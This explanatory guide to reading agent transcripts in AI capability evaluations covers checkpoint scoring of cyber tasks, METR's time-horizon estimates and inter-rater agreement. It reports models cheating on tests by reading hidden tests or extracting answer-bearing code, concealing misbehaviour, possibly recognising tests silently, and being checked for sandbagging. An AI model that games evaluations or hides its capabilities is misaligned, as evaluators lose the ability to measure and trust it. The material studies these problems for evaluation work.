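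The same hint made the newer model *less* likely to find the value. It did worse with the hint in 19 of the 20 pairs that differed. With the neutral message, Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always found the value but completed the task less often than its predecessor. An evaluator who compared only the pass rates might think the newer model had the same weakness as the older one, but more severely, when it was failing at a different stage.

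Shao and colleagues don't establish why the newer model failed after finding the value. Poor memory is one possible cause, and the set-up is another. The set-up limited each attempt to 90 commands and each reply to 1,024 tokens, and it ended an attempt after 12 consecutive protocol errors. Some of the late failures may therefore be spurious as well, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

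Three smaller tasks exposed other problems with the tests themselves:

- One was meant to show whether agents forget a secret over a longer task. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed four of five short versions and two of five long ones. But the long version also required the agent to find an additional route, and three attempts failed there. The two that found the route both used the secret correctly.
- On a task about recovering from a failed strategy, both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 attempts, so it couldn't distinguish between them.
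- Another task was meant to compare how agents respond when a retry succeeds and when it remains inconclusive. None of the 20 attempts reached a second inconclusive result, because the agents generally switched strategy after the first, so the comparison never took place.

All of these tasks are artificial, and the models come from one developer. The numbers don't apply to real intrusions, but the method could be used in any test where the evaluator can say in advance what the agent must have before it has a chance to use the ability being tested.

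### Two in twenty or two in five

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can exploit a certain flaw deep inside a simulated network. The agent makes 20 attempts, reaches the flaw in five of them and exploits it in two. The overall success rate is the product of two others:

2/20 = 5/20 × 2/5

The 10% figure measures how often this agent completes the whole attack alone, with this scaffold and budget. Once the agent reaches the flaw, it exploits it 40% of the time. A threshold for fully autonomous attacks should be compared with the 10% figure, since that covers the whole attack. The 40% figure is more relevant to an attacker who already has access to the network or can do the early steps without the agent's help.

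Neither figure supports a claim of inability. The 10% could rise sharply if someone removed an early obstacle. For example, if a hint led the agent to the flaw in 95% of attempts and it still exploited the flaw in 40% of those attempts, the overall rate would be 38%. The 40% is based on only five attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Those five may also be unusual, for example because the agent happened to make good choices early on.

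The problem remains if the agent never succeeds. Twenty failures put an upper limit of about 14% on the success rate for the whole attack, by the same calculation as for unseen refusals. If only five of those attempts reached the flaw, the upper limit on the agent's success rate at exploiting it is about 45%, and if none did, the attempts put no upper limit on that rate.

An evaluator can get better evidence by starting new attempts from the point of the flaw. The institute plans something similar for the Zero Energy simulation, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as attackers with a foothold in the network.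 Their success is strong evidence of what they can do from that foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

### Finding the key moments in a very long transcript

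Working out where an attempt stopped is hard when the transcript runs to hundreds of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this, developed at UK AISI with Meridian Labs. The tool builds on Inspect Scout and turns a transcript into a report arranged along a timeline.

The evaluator first describes the task and defines the kinds of activity to look for. The tool then extracts recorded facts, such as token use, messages from human operators and the launch of sub-agents (agents to which the main agent delegates work). Language models label what the agent was doing at each point. Every label and event in the report links back to the passage it came from, so a reader can check it.

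The researchers demonstrated the tool on a machine learning project, not a cyberattack. Claude Opus 4.7 had to devise a method, test it and write a paper. It launched 79 sub-agents, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. The report shows that the run began with a long stretch spent mostly on permissions and tools, and that about three quarters of the tokens went to writing and reviewing the paper. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses.

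The agent may have formed hypotheses more often than that last figure suggests, because each output could have only one main label and the tool may have missed hypotheses that appeared alongside other work. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the labelling, five times for each output, and gave the same label every time for 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake, and the researchers had no independent human labels to compare them with.

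Pilditch and colleagues call their analysis "descriptive rather than confirmatory". It covers one run and can't separate the agent's preferences from the effects of a poor scaffold or unrecorded reasoning. They would need repeated runs on several tasks, expert labels and a statistical model to draw conclusions about capability. An evaluator could use a report like this to find where a failed attack stalled, but would need an experiment like Shao and colleagues' to establish the cause.

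### When a good plan looks like a near success

Readers who look for partial progress can overestimate it, because language models write fluent, confident plans even for things they can't do. In a failed attempt at the depot task, the agent might write that the service probably doesn't check who owns a note, and that it will request the administrator's note next. If the agent listed that idea among six others and never tested it, the correct guess may have been lucky, just as a pass can be. A reader who knows the solution will still recognise the right idea and may conclude that the agent was one step from the flag.

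Shao and colleagues guard against this by giving credit for a checkpoint only if evidence for it appears in the transcript, for example in the output of a command, so attempting the right action isn't enough. For the depot task, a reader following this rule would record separately whether the agent suggested the missing check, whether it confirmed the flaw and whether it obtained the note.

The same caution applies to labels from a language model. In the *Transect* example, a sub-agent received instructions to fix the problems listed in a critical review of the draft paper, then opened the review. All five times, the labelling model classified this as responding to the assessment. The labelled passage shows only that the sub-agent opened the file, and a reader would have to check the later edits to learn whether the sub-agent fixed anything.

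Even confirmed progress can be far from success. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the value it needed in 249 attempts but completed only 90 of them. The older model almost always finished after finding the value, but a reader who therefore counted the newer model's other 159 attempts as near successes would have greatly overestimated it.

An evaluator still shouldn't ignore a promising plan, since underestimating a model is usually worse than overestimating it. The evaluator can restart the agent from the point where it stopped, with a larger budget, and see whether it finishes. Ten failed restarts would put an upper limit of about 26% on the agent's success rate from that point.

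## METR's time horizons for two OpenAI models and how reading changed them

An agent's pass rate on one long task is a poor guide to how it would do on shorter or longer ones. METR therefore combines results from tasks of many lengths into one figure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

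METR reads transcripts before it settles on a time horizon, and its reports on two OpenAI models show how much this can matter. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in November 2025, different decisions about faulty tasks and cheating changed the estimate by a factor of about two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, the decision about cheating alone changed it by a factor of more than 20.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

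Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. For most tasks they timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted every attempt as a pass or a failure, even on tasks with graded scores, and fitted this curve to the results:

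p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent solves a task of length t. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

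Kwa and colleagues calculated a confidence interval by resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The interval reflects chance variation in which tasks are in the collection. It doesn't account for labelling mistakes, because a pass obtained by unnoticed cheating counts as a pass in every resample.

The human times are also uncertain. On a few tasks from METR's own work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who knew the code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The same ratio between horizons can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about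 equally hard for AI models, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are more reliable than any single horizon because many errors affect all the models alike.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or sustain themselves outside human control, so it was mainly worried about underestimating them. Its standard time-horizon estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2 hours 17 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.

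To check whether the estimate was too low, METR's staff read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine, but others were spurious because the task was ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. The staff identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated the horizon without them. They also calculated what the horizon would have been if they had counted passes achieved by cheating.

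| Treatment | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (all tasks, cheating counts as failure) | 2h42m | 1h15m to 5h50m |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3h28m | – |
| Cheating counts as success | about 3h50m | up to about 10h |
| Both changes | about 5h15m | 2h to 17h24m |

All the alternative estimates fall inside the standard interval, and METR concluded that none of them would change its risk assessment. Removing the faulty tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and the newer model by about 28%, so the comparison between them hardly changed.

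Faulty tasks lower the measured horizons of stronger agents more, because they make up a larger share of those agents' failures. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. Its horizon was about 10 hours on all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty ones, a rise of 56%. The imaginary agent is unrealistically good, since it benefits from every lucky pass and perhaps some cheated ones, but it gives a rough idea of the longest horizon that the task collection could measure at the time.

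The token budget probably did not limit the model's performance much. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

### How METR found and rescored the cheating

GPT-5 read 385 attempts from the two sets of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and flagged 27 as possible cheating. People reviewed these and confirmed 14. METR changes a pass to a failure only if the cheating is unambiguous.

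The 14 changes affected less than 4% of the attempts but lowered the estimate by almost 30%. They also lowered the upper end of the interval from 10 hours to 6.

Nearly half of the flags were false alarms, which human reviewers removed. Missed cheating is harder to rule out because people reviewed only the flagged attempts. On known examples from other models, GPT-5 caught 95% of the cheating. If it did equally well here, it missed about one case, which would barely matter. But a new model may cheat in ways the old examples don't include.

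METR has since described a broader search in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and people all flag attempts, and several reviewers check the flags before deciding the scores.

### Why reading only failures is biased

METR calls its search for faulty tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it investigated only failed attempts. As with τ-Bench Airline, reading only failures can reveal tasks that are unfairly hard but not ones that are unfairly easy, so the tasks removed will mostly be ones that lowered the score. METR's check for cheating did cover successful attempts, but it wasn't designed to find lucky passes or remembered answers.

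This bias is mostly conservative for METR's purpose, because an estimate that is somewhat too high can still show that a model is not dangerous. The same procedure would be a poor way to show that a model had become more capable.

Removing spurious failures can also lower the horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, and the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A broken easy task can therefore make a strong model look stronger than it is. The effect was large only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks.

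### What the chain of thought added on sandbagging

A model that sandbagged, or deliberately failed some tasks, would also get a misleadingly short time horizon. The evaluators looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Thirty came from fictional scenarios in which a model can harm people to protect its goals, 20 from a set of tests called Subversion Strategy Evals, and 31 from RE-Bench. The evaluators read the first 30 themselves and used GPT-5 to scan the other 51. GPT-5 flagged seven for sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms.

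This is weak evidence, as METR acknowledges. Only the 31 RE-Bench transcripts show the model attempting the kind of task that determines the horizon, and 11 of those came from an early version. Even if all 31 were a random sample from the final model, finding no sandbagging would only rule out a rate above about 9%. The GPT-5 scanner had caught 79% of the artificial sandbagging examples in METR's labelled dataset, and allowing for the examples it missed raises that limit to about 12%. The search would also miss any sandbagging the model didn't write about.

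The evaluators therefore also relied on OpenAI's statement, which they could not independently verify, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. They noted that the time horizon fitted the trend and the model's scores on other benchmarks. This agreement is good evidence against sandbagging only on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence against sandbagging on every test.

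### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make the time-horizon measurement unusable. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one case the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

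| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

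For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate by only about 40%. Sol cheated more, but it was also close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. The enlarged set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted, and none takes more than 30. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 270-hour figure is nine times the length of the longest task, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

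### How four labels can change a horizon tenfold

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one-hour tasks, ten at four-hour tasks and ten at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in nine of the one-hour attempts and seven of the four-hour attempts. In the 16-hour attempts, it succeeds without cheating in three, fails in three and gets a passing score by cheating in four.

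The table shows the time horizons from fitting METR's curve to these results, without METR's weighting for similar tasks. The last row also includes ten attempts by the agent at 64-hour tasks, one of which succeeds.

| | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating left out | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-hour tasks solved | 3 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 50% time horizon | 7.8 hours | 14 hours | 80 hours |
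| 80% time horizon | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 50% time horizon with 64-hour tasks added | 8 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |

Changing four of the 30 labels to count cheated passes as successes raises the 50% horizon from 7.8 hours to 80 hours. The agent then succeeds 70% of the time on both four-hour and 16-hour tasks. The data no longer show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the fitted curve continues at a gentle slope far beyond the longest task. The 80% horizon barely changes because it lies among the shorter tasks, where nobody disputes the labels.

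Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives a moderate estimate of 14 hours, but a single result could change it substantially because only six attempts remain on the longest tasks. One more success among those six would have raised the horizon to 39 hours, and one fewer would have lowered it to about 8.6 hours. The problem was worse for Sol, because excluding cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

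Labels on easy tasks also affect the estimate. If the agent had solved all ten of the one-hour attempts, the 80-hour estimate would fall to 33 hours, for the same reason Opus 4.6's horizon fell in METR's experiment.

Adding longer tasks helps most. Once the agent has failed most of the 64-hour tasks, the curve has to fall before 64 hours, and the choice of scoring rule changes the horizon by a factor of about two instead of ten. More attempts at the existing tasks would not help in the same way, because the agent might cheat on them again.

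### When counting cheating as failure is cautious

An evaluator who counts a cheated pass as a failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the task honestly, while one who counts it as a success assumes that it could. Evaluators who leave it out assume that the agent would have done about as well as in its other attempts, as they also do when they drop refusals. Honest attempts at the same tasks would usually give a time horizon between the one calculated with cheated passes as failures and the one calculated with them as successes.

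The standard rule is therefore cautious for a claim that a model is *at least* as capable as its score. Someone who wants to show rapid progress, for example, shouldn't get credit for answers the model extracted from hidden files. But the rule is the least cautious of the three for a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because it treats every doubtful attempt as evidence of inability. The rule would have badly underrated Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench, where the model looked up answers to tasks it could solve honestly.

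An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can't do something should therefore check whether the claim still holds when cheating counts as success. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With both corrections, the upper end of the interval for the model's time horizon was 17.4 hours, and METR judged that the result "still seems far from concerning".

METR's risk conclusion, however, covered models up to six months in the future. Using the standard scoring, METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and judged that even 20 hours would fall short of the dangerous level. If that projection rose in the same proportion as the estimate did with both corrections, it would be about 26 hours. The margin of safety was therefore smaller than it appears under the standard scoring, but this rough calculation doesn't make the conclusion wrong, since it counts every cheated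 pass as a success and METR didn't specify the horizon at which the danger would begin.

A time horizon of over 270 hours puts no useful limit on what Sol can do, so the time-horizon test could not support a claim that Sol lacks a capability.

The best remedy is again to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. Stricter instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

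### What METR's risk conclusions rested on

The time horizon was only one part of METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR also gave the model two programming projects that its evaluators thought would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and people graded the results. Counting attempts by an early version, the model failed all five attempts at each project, though one attempt was a partial success. If the attempts are comparable, ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%. METR also argued that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, and it relied on several assurances from OpenAI, including that the company knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results.

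For Sol, METR relied on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

That conclusion is plausible. The Decoder gives an earlier estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 to 270 hours takes about four doublings, or roughly 16 months at the recent rate of one every four months. A jump that large should have been visible on other benchmarks.

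But neither source of evidence is as good as a working test. The trend can't reveal a sudden break from the trend, which is what an assessor most needs to notice. The other benchmark scores came from the developer, and cheating might have affected them too.

METR also found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour, so METR reasoned that the company would probably also detect something worse. It added that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also tested Sol, found that it mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This complicates the reassurance, because Sol may have recognised tests less often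 or recognised them without saying so, and a reader of its transcripts can't easily tell which.

METR was also running short of hard tasks. In June, before its report on Sol, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its September assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

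### The developer's right to review the text

METR evaluated both OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the reports before publication. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

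This matters more for Sol than for the earlier model. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, which would include a horizon it measured on a released model. But Sol's horizon was unusable, and the conclusion depended partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. The more an assessment relies on evidence shared by the developer, the more control the developer has over what outsiders can check.

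METR's later agreements with Anthropic varied. Anthropic could review and edit the text about Mythos 5.1, which METR then approved. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and the published assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

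## How well human readers agree when they grade transcripts

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell by almost 30% because reviewers judged 14 attempts to be cheating. Other careful reviewers might have counted ten or 18. An evaluator can check how much a result depends on who read the transcripts by having two or more people label the same transcripts separately and comparing their labels. This measures inter-rater reliability, which is how much independent readers agree beyond what chance would produce.

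### Why 90% agreement can be poor

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of transcripts that both readers labeled the same way, but it misleads when most transcripts are unremarkable. Two people looking for cheating in 100 transcripts could agree on nearly all of them because most clearly contain none, yet disagree about the few that might.

| | Reader B flags | Reader B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
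| Reader A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 transcripts, but someone who cleared every transcript without reading it would also agree with Reader A on 90. Of the 15 transcripts that at least one reader flagged, both flagged only five.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

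κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each reader kept the same flagging rate but chose transcripts at random. Each reader flags 10%, so both would flag the same transcript 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would clear it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. That makes p_e 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement, and it is 0 for the person who clears every transcript without reading it. If cheating had been common, and the two readers had flagged the same 45 transcripts, cleared the same 45 and each flagged five that the other cleared, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.8.

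Two real studies show the same contrast. The annotators in *Hippo* (2026) labelled 200 transcripts of web-browsing agents and agreed on 97.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.95. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, two reviewers accepted or rejected existing labels for why the agents had failed. They agreed 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53, because they accepted nearly everything. The same reviewers checked 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread. The percentages imply that 23 diagrams were rejected by at least one reviewer and only ten by both.

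Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose two readers each flag 90% of the transcripts that contain cheating and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, and their mistakes are independent. If half the transcripts contain cheating, the readers agree 89% of the time and kappa is 0.78. If only 2% contain cheating, they agree 96% of the time but kappa falls to 0.42. A low kappa for a rare behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the readers were careless, and kappas from collections with very different rates of the behaviour aren't comparable.

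Kappa is also unstable when few transcripts contain the behaviour. If Reader B had cleared one of the five transcripts that both readers flagged, kappa would have been 0.36 instead of 0.44. It is worth publishing the four counts in the table along with kappa, so that anyone can see how few cases it is based on.

### Several readers, ordered grades and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two readers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, but in its usual form it needs the same number of labels for every transcript and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

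α = 1 − D_o / D_e

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) reports very low agreement among three people who marked the points in agents' runs where someone should have stepped in. Their observed disagreement was 0.2738 and the expected disagreement was 0.2874, so Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, barely above chance and far below his threshold of 0.667 for even tentative reliability. The readers disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how often to intervene, and their totals ranged from 6 to 15 flags.

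When grades are ordered, a measure of agreement needs to account for how far apart two grades are. The five annotators in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) graded the signs of a shortcut as absent, weak or emerging, or stable or dominant. Confusing "absent" with "weak" is a smaller error than confusing "absent" with "stable", so the researchers used a weighted kappa that counts the second error four times as much. The weighted kappa averaged 0.874. Alpha can also weight disagreements by distance.

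Missing labels are common because reading transcripts is slow. If four people split 60 transcripts equally and two of them read each one, each person labels only 30. Researchers can still compute alpha using all the labels they have.

### Readers who wrote the categories

The best-known study of agreement on agent transcripts produced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. The researchers wanted to know why multi-agent systems, which split a task among several agents that communicate with one another, often do little better than a single agent. With six expert annotators, they studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's specification, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result.

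The researchers developed the categories through repeated studies of how well the annotators agreed, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. That is high for a list of 14 failures, several of which can occur in the same transcript.

But the 0.88 came from the same process that produced the categories, so it is evidence that people who have worked on a set of definitions together can apply them consistently. Someone who has only the written definitions may do worse, because the group may not have written down everything it agreed on. Talking through disagreements can also raise the figure without improving anyone's reading. If the two readers in the worked example settled their ten disagreements through discussion and then calculated kappa, it would be 1, but it would not indicate how they would label the next 100 transcripts.

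*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) comes closer to testing a newcomer. A second annotator, with 14 years of experience in computer science, practised on separate material and then labelled 150 failures from GitHub, 50 steps without a failure and 80 records from the research literature, without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa ranged from 0.61, for the stage at which a failure in the literature occurred, to 0.79, for its source. The material and categories differ from MAST's, so the annotator being new can't explain the whole gap from MAST's 0.88. Still, an evaluator who gives a rubric to a new reader should probably expect agreement closer to these figures than to 0.88.

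A stricter design uses two groups that never meet. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate three-person panels labelled the same 182 failed attempts, using short definitions with examples. If two such panels agree, the agreement must come from the written rubric and the transcripts, since the panels share no discussions.

### Security specialists

Hacking transcripts are harder to read than most. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published match to the tests in a cyber assessment. Three models attempted ten capture-the-flag challenges twice each, producing 60 transcripts. Two raters from a pool of four independently labelled each transcript without knowing which agent had produced it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.819, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.78.

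The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from a published solution, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold on the machine. The raters marked each checkpoint as reached or not instead of giving an overall impression, which is probably the main reason they agreed so well.

The design may also have inflated the measured agreement. Each challenge had a single route, so the checkpoints came in a fixed order, and an agent that got stuck at the third had failed all the later ones. Two raters can agree on those later checkpoints without much reading. Kappa and alpha correct for chance using the overall success rate, so when they are calculated over all the checkpoints together, they can be somewhat higher simply because raters know that early checkpoints are easy and late ones are rarely reached. Agreement on the furthest checkpoint the agent reached, which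 matters most, could be lower.

Judging what an agent was allowed to do is harder. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, judged whether each of 4,897 agent actions stayed within the agreed scope. They were unanimous on 88.1% of the actions, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.64 because 7.7% of the actions were violations. Specialists can agree far more closely on other questions. In *PentestEval* (2025), three penetration testers ranked possible attacks by priority with an alpha of 0.98, though they were writing model answers rather than grading a transcript.

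Some validation work uses only one reader. The 99.0% accuracy that Dubois and colleagues reported for their refusal scanner is agreement with one person, so it doesn't show whether a second reader would have separated partial from indirect refusals in the same way. They considered one reader enough because refusals are relatively objective, and they recommend several for subjective features.

### Where readers part ways

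Readers usually agree about what happened in a transcript but disagree about why it happened. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students labelled transcripts of computer-use agents, and a second person read 30% of them. For *hacktrace* (2026), someone outside the research team labelled 305 coding transcripts for shortcuts, and the researchers compared those labels with their own final ones. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 master's and doctoral students looked for the root cause of failures in long transcripts, producing 310 pairs of labels to compare.

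| Question | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | 89.2% to 98.6% | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* |
| Did it take a shortcut? | 97.0% | *hacktrace* |
| What kind of shortcut? | 78.5% | *hacktrace* |
| Which role in the system caused the failure? | 66.1% | *LongRCA Bench* |
| Which step caused it? | 40.3% | *LongRCA Bench* |

These are raw percentages from different collections, and a question with hundreds of possible answers leaves more room to disagree than a yes-or-no question. But the disagreements about steps were often large. In 38.1% of the pairs, the two readers chose steps more than 20 apart.

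Disagreement about where an agent failed makes it hard to judge how close a failed attack came to succeeding. One reader may blame the moment when the agent misread a program's output, and another the moment 50 steps later when it gave up on the right idea. The first reader will probably think the agent was far from success, and the second that it nearly succeeded. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people read each of 536 failures in multi-agent systems. All three picked the same point of failure in 73.9% of cases, which is much better agreement than in the long transcripts, but they still disagreed on about a quarter of the failures.

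Readers also disagree about intent. Suppose the agent in the depot task lists the files on its machine and opens one that happens to contain the flag. One reader sees ordinary exploration, and another sees a search for the answer. They can't tell from the transcript who is right unless the model wrote down its reason. Agreement seems to be generally lower for categories that depend on how or why an agent went wrong. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on where a risk came from and on what harm it could do, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. CAISI's definition of cheating ignores what the model intended, so readers who apply it don't have to judge intent.

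Graders can still disagree about whether a shortcut was allowed. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy or badly built hacking challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut, and that even a human reviewer can't always tell the two apart. The two teams that audited τ-Bench Airline had a similar problem with rules. They agreed on 41 of 50 tasks, a kappa of 0.64, although both had the policy and the answer key. Better readers would not fix this if the instructions left out what was forbidden.

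### What helps

The most effective way to improve agreement is to ask about things a reader can point to in the transcript. Two people can check whether any output shows the administrator's note, but they would have to guess whether the agent nearly solved the task. The capture-the-flag checkpoints follow this approach, as does a rule that each label must cite the messages that support it. Some judgments can't be turned into questions of this kind. The engineers who reviewed transcripts for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) had an overall kappa of 0.82, but they rejected more of the examples in the categories that called for interpretation.

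Readers should not know which model they are reading or how it scored. A reader who expects a famous model to be capable may see too many failures as near successes, and one who knows that an attempt passed may look less hard for problems. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two reviewers saw the instruction, the history and the agent's output, but not the model's identity, the automatic score, the reference label or each other's judgments. Blinding is harder with long hacking transcripts. The scorer's reply to a submitted flag usually reveals the result, so someone has to remove it, and a habit such as B4's repeated apologies identifies the model to readers who have seen it before. Readers should still see the intended solution, because it made CAISI's AI reviewers much more reliable.

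First labels also need to be independent, and some high kappas come from labels that weren't. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports values from 0.78 to 0.94 for failures of coding agents, but both annotators worked from draft labels and evidence written by Claude Opus 4.6. When both left a line of the draft unchanged, they counted as agreeing, whether or not either would have written it unprompted. The draft saved a great deal of work on more than 63,000 steps. Having the annotators label a small sample without it could have shown how much it influenced them.

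A "cannot tell" option keeps readers from guessing. Milner and colleagues included "unclear" among their labels for flags that appeared only in a model's reasoning, and used it for one of 127. Others remove doubtful cases. The reviewers for *OSReward* (2026) discarded transcripts with unresolved problems instead of forcing a label, and *LongRCA Bench* dropped 60 of 1,200 for ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. Removing doubtful cases is reasonable when the aim is a clean set of examples for testing AI judges. In a dangerous capability assessment, those cases may be the interesting ones and should stay in the count. If readers examine 100 passes, reject 12 and can't decide about eight, the evaluator can report that between 80 and 88 are valid.

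The disagreements then have to be settled, usually by a third reader or through discussion. Kappa should be calculated from the labels given before this step, as it was in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. Those original labels should also be kept, because they can show what went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?*, one of the four categories of failure had a kappa of only 0.374, and it accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels added in the final version. The individual readers had apparently overlooked that category more than they had argued about it, so they needed a clearer definition or a checklist.

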